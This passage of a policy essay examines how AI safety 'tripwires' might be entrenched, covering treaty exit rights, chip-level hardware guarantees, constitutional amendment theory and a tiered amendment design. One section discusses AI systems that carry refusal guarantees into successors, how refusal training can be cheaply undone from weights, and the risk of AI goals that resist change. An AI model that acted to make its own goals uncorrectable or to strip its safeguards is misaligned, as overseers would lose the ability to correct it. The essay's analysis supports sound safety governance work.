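Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may act against an imminent attack, but far fewer would accept a strike on a data centre because of what a model trained there might eventually do.

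Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. Those sanctions bound North Korea because the Security Council imposed them, and the Council's decisions bind all UN members. The resolution did not authorise force, so it is a good precedent for Council sanctions but a poor one for attacks by individual states. The Council also could not act against the United States or China, since both have vetoes.

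Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that states will protect themselves with or without a treaty. Stating the power openly lets the agreement restrict it. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, normally come after sanctions or diplomacy, and stop once the threat has gone. The executive council would review each action. This argument is a reasonable case for having rules if states would use force anyway, but the reviewers would at first be the two countries most able to carry out the strikes.

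The use of force can also lead members to leave a treaty. Scher and colleagues list the June 2025 strikes on Iran among their precedents, and Iranian legislators cite those strikes as a reason to leave the NPT.

Under the draft, the council can amend the agreement by itself, and other parties may only make recommendations. This gives smaller states particular reason to worry, because they could acquire new duties without their consent and escape them only by giving up their chips. When members have no vote on the rules, the right to leave is one of their few protections against domination. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version gives every party a veto over amendments to the main text, which makes its strict exit terms easier to defend.

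Exit rights deserve the most protection when leaving mainly affects whoever leaves. A departing member of the Moloch DAO took only their own share of the treasury, but a state leaving a treaty would take chip clusters that could endanger everyone else. A fairer compromise would free the state from rules adopted after it left, but hold it to the duties on dangerous equipment that it accepted when it joined.

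### Chips that fall back to stricter rules

Hardware could make those remaining duties less dependent on force. Aarne and Petrie study flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposed technology in which a tamper-resistant processor on each AI chip enforces agreed rules. In their basic design, several major states must all sign each update to the rules, and an update expires after perhaps three months. If the states can't agree on a new update and nobody extends the old one, the chips lock.

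This would let any of those states coerce the others. A state that had secretly learned to bypass the rules on its own chips could disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign. One remedy is to let a majority of the states extend the current rules.

Another is a baseline ruleset, a stricter set of rules that the chip returns to when its current rules expire. It would allow any computation that is small enough. It could also permanently allow some approved uses, such as running models that experts had confirmed to be safe, while blocking research on the most advanced AI.

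A state that leaves the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty escapes its restrictions. Under a baseline ruleset, a state could reject the latest rules without switching off the tripwire. It would face tighter restrictions, but its people could keep using much of the AI they already had.

Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights because it would also limit the states that write the rules. Even if all those states agreed, they could not stop people from running sufficiently small models, and so could not censor those models everywhere. The guaranteed uses would give chip owners a small non-domination baseline, enforced by the same device as the tripwire.

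Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline ruleset to be very difficult to build into early versions of the technology, though engineers might add it later. They would also like to restrict future rules, for example by banning any that favour particular states, but such a ban is hard to define precisely enough for a chip to apply.

A ratchet that only allowed rules to become more permissive would be easier, because chip owners could decline any update that removed options. It would work as a non-regression clause for their freedom, but it would also let them decline new safety rules and security fixes, which makes it a bad way to protect a tripwire.

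A permanent right to run small computations could become dangerous too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in just over four years, a training run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10<sup>24</sup> today. Guaranteeing the use of particular models that experts had already tested would be safer than guaranteeing all training below a fixed size.

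### Guarantees passed to successor systems

Developers could also build a safeguard into an AI system itself, but the safeguard might disappear when they replace the system. Patell and Guest (2026) discuss this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, while asking how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is to build AI systems that refuse to help with such an attack. But AI systems already help develop later ones, so a system with this safeguard might help build a successor without it.

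Patell and Guest suggest allowing each system to help build a successor only if the successor would carry the same guarantee. This would prevent developers from removing the guarantee in two steps, by using the restricted system to create an unrestricted one and then switching to it.

Patell and Guest expect the method to be extremely difficult. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and making the refusal last through many generations would presumably be harder. Rivals would also need evidence that the United States had no secret system without the guarantee. Anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. Human engineers could also build an unrestricted successor without the system's help, as long as they still had the skills.

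This method would be dangerous if it worked, because it is meant to make an AI system's goals harder to change, and many researchers think people must be able to change them to prevent accidents. Patell and Guest warn that a technique able to preserve respect for other countries' sovereignty could equally preserve badly chosen or malicious principles. Members of a treaty can renegotiate it or leave, but people who depended on AI systems to build new ones might have no way to remove a bad guarantee.

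Developers could reduce this danger by designing each system to help remove the guarantee only if several rival governments authorised it, much as states would jointly sign new rules for AI chips. The United States could not then abandon its promise alone, and the governments together could still correct a mistake. But each system would need a reliable way to recognise a genuine authorisation, and its developer must not be able to forge one.

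## How hard to change should a protected rule be?

If every AI system passed a guarantee on to its successors, the guarantee would last whether or not it was good. Anyone who entrenches a rule takes some of that risk, because later people may have better information and different views. Philosophers disagree about whether it is fair to bind those later people, and political scientists disagree about whether making rules hard to amend works.

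### Jefferson's objection and Madison's reply

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not burden the next. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after that period. This is the classic statement of the dead-hand objection, which holds that past generations have no right to rule the present one.

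Jefferson expected the objection that people can always repeal a law they dislike. He thought the power to repeal would be enough only if a majority could easily get its way. In practice, he wrote, representation is unequal, and factions and bribery obstruct repeal.

Madison replied in February 1790 that constitutions that lapsed regularly would lose the respect that comes with age, and that a country might be left with no government between one constitution and the next. He also argued that later generations benefit from some debts, such as those taken on to repel an invader, so it is fair to ask them to help with repayment. And people who leave a law in force can be presumed to accept it. Without such a presumption, even majority rule would lack authority, since nobody born into a society has agreed to be outvoted.

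Presumed consent is a reasonable defence of an ordinary statute but a poor defence of an entrenched rule, because a rule that takes a two-thirds vote to repeal can survive with 60 per cent of voters against it. Madison's worry about a gap between old rules lapsing and new ones taking effect is more persuasive, and it applies to AI safeguards because a developer could release a dangerous model during the gap.

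### Disagreement and temptation

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives another argument against entrenchment in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). He accepts that people may bind themselves against a known weakness, for example by locking a drinks cupboard. But he also imagines Bridget, who settles on a strict religious faith, locks up her theology books and tells a friend never to return the key. Months later she has doubts and asks for it. Waldron argues that if the friend refuses, he sides with her earlier belief against her present doubts.

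Waldron thinks constitutional rights usually resemble Bridget's library. Citizens disagree in good faith about what free speech or privacy requires, and they still disagree after writing a right into the constitution. Judges then have to decide what it means, but they disagree too and settle the matter by voting. Waldron sees no good reason to prefer a majority of judges to a majority of elected representatives.

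Defenders of precommitment reply that some rules, such as those on free elections, let people keep disagreeing and change their minds later. Waldron answers that people disagree about these rules too. In 2007 the philosopher Wil Waluchow offered a more modest defence. He argued that people who disagree about the details of a right can still recognise that fear or prejudice sometimes distorts their judgement. They can therefore bind themselves against those occasions and let courts work out the details case by case.

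A company may want to relax an AI safety threshold because a rival's new product has tempted it, or because better tests have shown that the threshold was badly chosen. Outsiders often can't tell which, and the company's directors may not be sure themselves. That is a good reason to entrench an independent check on the evidence more firmly than the threshold itself.

### What the statistics show

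Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied how long constitutions last in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). According to an early draft, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, they set out to identify every replacement, amendment and suspension of a constitution in every independent state since 1789. They estimated that half of all constitutions last 19 years or less, the same lifespan Jefferson proposed.

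In their theory, the main threat to a constitution is an ambitious leader, often in a crisis. Strong enforcement can stop such a leader, and easy amendment can satisfy him without a new constitution. Gilbert, in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, summarises their finding that constitutions that are very easy or very hard to amend tend to be short-lived.

This seems to favour a moderate level of difficulty. However, the measure of difficulty combined the formal procedure with how often countries amended their constitutions. A country whose parties compromise readily may amend its constitution often and also keep it for a long time, without the amendment rule causing either.

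Ginsburg and Melton later tested the formal rules separately, in a 2015 article on 790 past and present constitutions. They found that the rules did not predict how often countries amended their constitutions. The effects were never statistically significant and often ran in the opposite direction from the one expected. They attributed more influence to "amendment culture", a country's shared habits and attitudes about changing its constitution.

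Similar amendment rules can produce very different results. Alabama and Japan both require a large majority in two legislative chambers, 60 per cent in Alabama and two-thirds in Japan, followed by a popular vote. When Gilbert wrote in 2017, Alabama was amending its constitution about eight times a year, and Japan had never amended its postwar constitution. He suggests that Alabamans may agree with one another more than the Japanese do. Richard Albert similarly argues in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* that the text of an amendment rule is not enough to judge how hard a constitution is to change.

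In *Constitutions Unentrenched*, Versteeg and Zackin (2016) found that most democracies now revise their constitutions frequently, which they don't treat as a failure. Drafters who wanted to limit the discretion of judges and officials wrote very specific texts and kept updating them. An AI safety rule that names an exact test involves the same trade-off, because precise wording is harder to reinterpret but goes out of date sooner.

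Tsebelis (2025), in *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, argues that countries with rigid constitutions should all have few amendments, while countries with flexible ones may have few or many. A demanding rule prevents amendments, but an easy one only permits them, and politicians may be content with the constitution they have. Tsebelis argues that earlier researchers looked for the wrong pattern. A researcher who compares only averages can easily miss the one he predicts.

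Tsebelis tested the idea on 103 democracies. His index of rigidity combines the number of bodies that must agree to an amendment with the majority each one needs. Most countries score between about 0.5 and 1.75. His estimates imply that a country scoring 0.5 amends its constitution in about 37 per cent of years, and one scoring 1.5 in about 7 per cent. Experts graded the amendments by importance, and his team graded those of countries for which no expert replied. Without minor amendments, the figures fall to about 18 and 3 per cent.

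The evidence is weaker among the most democratic countries. When Tsebelis limits the sample to the 72 countries with the highest democracy scores, his full model is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level when it covers all amendments, but it still is when it covers only the more important ones.

The studies conflict partly because they use different data and measures. Ginsburg and Melton included dictatorships, where a ruler may be able to get any amendment he wants, and counted trivial and fundamental amendments equally. Their measure of rigidity is also almost uncorrelated with Tsebelis's (0.09), so the two rank countries very differently. Versteeg and Zackin judge entrenchment by how often countries amend their constitutions, so their measure cannot show whether the formal rules affect that frequency.

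Tsebelis's method seems best suited to studying what a rule can prevent, although countries that dislike change may also choose rigid rules. None of these studies measures whether a stricter amendment rule keeps the particular provision it covers from being removed, which is what matters for a tripwire.

### How an entrenched rule falls behind

Gilbert's model shows why a demanding rule may fail to provide even stability. He uses seven voters, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with 99. Suppose there is one voter at each position from 1 to 99 on how strict a law should be, and each prefers whichever option is nearer to their own position. Under majority rule, the law settles at 50, the median voter's position, with 49 voters on either side.

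If a change needs 66 votes, any law from 34 to 66 is stable. A law at 34 cannot be made stricter because only 65 voters want a stricter one, and a law at 66 cannot be made laxer because only 65 want a laxer one.

Now suppose every voter moves up 16 places, perhaps because AI systems have become more dangerous. The median is now 66, but a law at 50 still stands because only 65 voters want a stricter one. If everyone moves up one more place, 66 voters want a stricter law, which is enough to change it. But the least demanding of them is at 51 and likes 52 no better than 50, so in whole steps the law can move only to 51. The median is now 67, and 57 voters would prefer a law at 67 to one at 51, nine too few to change it.

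If opinion keeps rising by one place a year, the law can rise at the same rate, but it stays 16 places behind the median. Gilbert calls this entrenchment failure, because the law changes as often as it would under majority rule but is less popular. With a threshold of 90 votes, the law would trail by 40 places.

A sudden change of opinion causes less trouble than a slow one. If every voter had moved up 40 places at once, 69 of them would have preferred the new median of 90 to the old law at 50, enough to make the whole change in one vote.

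Gilbert admits that good evidence is hard to find, because legislatures rarely vote on proposals they expect to fail. He and a colleague found 37 cases in which they could rank conflicting measures on the same ballot by how far each departed from existing law. The milder measure got more votes in 24 of them. Texas also amended its constitution in 2007, 2011, 2013 and 2015 to gradually extend a tax exemption for disabled veterans' homes. Gilbert thinks France's Fourth Republic fell in 1958 partly because its amendments were too small to end its political paralysis, though the crisis in Algeria makes that case hard to interpret.

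His remedy is a constitutional convention, where people can accept a large change on one issue in return for a concession on another. This would be risky for an AI safeguard, because negotiators might trade it away.

The model measures a law's success by how closely it follows opinion, but whether a safeguard should do so depends on why opinion has changed. A delay in changing a threshold is harmful if a company's directors have learned that the threshold is too lax, but useful if they want to relax it because a rival has overtaken the company.

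A non-regression clause can make a law harder to weaken than to strengthen. Gilbert doesn't discuss such a clause, but his reasoning extends to it. Suppose a stricter law needs 50 of the 99 votes and a laxer one needs 66. The law then follows the median when opinion becomes stricter and falls behind only when opinion becomes laxer. The drawback is that a temporary scare can have a lasting effect. If everyone moves 16 places towards a stricter law and later moves back, the law can rise to 66 and stay there, although the median has returned to 50.

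### Tiered amendment rules

In *Tiered Constitutional Design*, Dixon and Landau (2018) propose making most of a constitution fairly easy to amend and a core much harder. They prefer this to a single moderate level of difficulty because it lets politicians update the rest of the text without making the core easy to change. Tiers are already common, as Hein's counts show, but drafters still have to make several choices.

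Drafters first have to choose which provisions belong in the upper tier. Dixon and Landau want this tier to defend basic democratic institutions, and warn that drafters may protect too much or too little. Portugal, for example, protected too much by including collectivisation, while the Cape franchise had too little protection because an ordinary majority could still change the make-up of the Senate.

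Drafters can define the upper tier with precise rules or general standards. A precise rule is easier to apply but also easier to evade. A standard can cover attacks that nobody foresaw, but judges may read it narrowly. In California, voters can propose a constitutional "amendment" by petition, but a more fundamental "revision" must first win two-thirds of the legislature. In 2008 voters used a petition to end same-sex marriage in the state, and the following year the California Supreme Court held that taking this right from a minority was only an amendment.

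Having more tiers lets drafters match each rule's protection more closely to what it needs, but it also leaves more room for dispute about which tier applies. Canada has several procedures for amending its constitution. In 2014 its Supreme Court had to decide which one applied to a change in who could fill the court's Quebec seats, and ruled that Parliament needed the consent of every province. Two or three tiers are probably enough for most AI rules.

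Dixon and Landau consider single-subject requirements for the upper tier, in addition to the usual means of entrenchment, such as larger majorities and delays. Single-subject requirements stop politicians from hiding an unpopular change in a popular package. The right procedure depends on the likely opponent. In El Salvador, requiring two votes with an election between them was a greater obstacle to the government than the three-quarters majority that replaced it.

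Dixon and Landau find that tiers are very hard to enforce where democracy is already fragile. They still think tiers can slow or deter an attack, and that pressure from citizens and politicians may matter alongside court rulings.

### A tripwire in three tiers

Dixon and Landau write about tiers in constitutions, but the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, shows how tiers can work for technical rules. Adding a new chemical to the treaty requires an amendment that countries must ratify. For chemicals already on the list, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries can tighten the limits for every member. Members must review the limits at least every four years in light of the science. The original treaty required members to halve their use of the main chemicals, known as CFCs, by the end of the 1990s. By 1992, they had agreed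 to end almost all CFC production in developed countries by 1996.

An AI tripwire could, for example, use a similar division, but the majorities would have to suit the legislature, treaty body or company concerned.

| Part of the tripwire | To strengthen it | To weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The duty to have a threshold and stop when a model crosses it; the evaluator's powers, funding and appointment; the amendment rules | Simple majority | Two votes of two-thirds, a year apart |
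| The danger the threshold represents, such as a model that can guide a non-expert to a biological weapon | Simple majority | Two-thirds and the evaluator's consent, for later models only |
| The tests and measurements | The independent evaluator | The evaluator, with published evidence that models it would newly allow do not pose the danger |

The middle tier is needed because a company can keep its duty to stop but change what triggers it, as Anthropic did when it redefined two thresholds. The tier also gives the evaluator a standard for judging new tests. Without that standard, the evaluator could gradually weaken the tripwire through technical updates, much as California's privacy agency narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions.

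The tests and measurements need to be easy to change because they can go out of date quickly. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer could match a model three years later with one twenty-seventh of the computing. If the first model was right at a computing threshold, the new one would be well below it, and the tripwire would not apply. The rule could fall steadily behind, as in Gilbert's model, if changing the threshold required a two-thirds vote in the legislature.

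This design gives the evaluator a great deal of power, so a company or government that wanted a weaker tripwire would try to influence the evaluator. The rules on the evaluator's appointment and funding therefore belong in the upper tier. A court would also need the power to reject a test that no model could fail, because otherwise such a test could satisfy the duty to have a threshold.

### Review dates and expiry dates

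Making a rule easy to update doesn't ensure that anyone updates it. Drafters can set a review date, or make the rule expire unless someone renews it.

New York has to ask its voters every 20 years whether to hold a convention to revise the state constitution. In 2017 more than four-fifths of those who answered voted no. Labour unions campaigned against a convention partly because it could have removed the constitution's protection of public pensions. A review that can change any rule can threaten good rules as well as bad ones, so a scheduled review of a tripwire should cover the threshold and tests but not the duty to stop.

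An expiry clause is riskier for a safeguard because opponents can end the safeguard by blocking renewal, as they could have done with the audits in the draft Great American AI Act. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

Expiry dates are more useful for exceptions to a safeguard than for the safeguard itself. Canada's constitution lets a legislature override certain rights, but each override lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it. Elections must also take place at least every five years, so voters can replace the legislators before an override lapses. Quebec used this power in 2019 for a law that bars some public employees from wearing religious symbols, and renewed the override in 2024. An expiry date forces a new vote if the legislature wants to keep an exception, but it doesn't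 guarantee that the exception will end.

A tripwire could work the same way. For example, a relaxed threshold would expire after two years and the stricter one would return, unless the evaluator confirmed that the evidence still supported the relaxation. This would avoid the gap Madison feared, because a threshold would always be in force.

If a measure becomes too lax over time, the automatic change could tighten it instead. For example, a limit on training computation could fall by a set percentage each year unless the evaluator found the reduction unnecessary. The lower limit would sometimes catch harmless models and cost their developers money. But developers would then have a reason to give the evaluator the evidence needed to correct the limit, rather than benefiting when nobody reviewed it.
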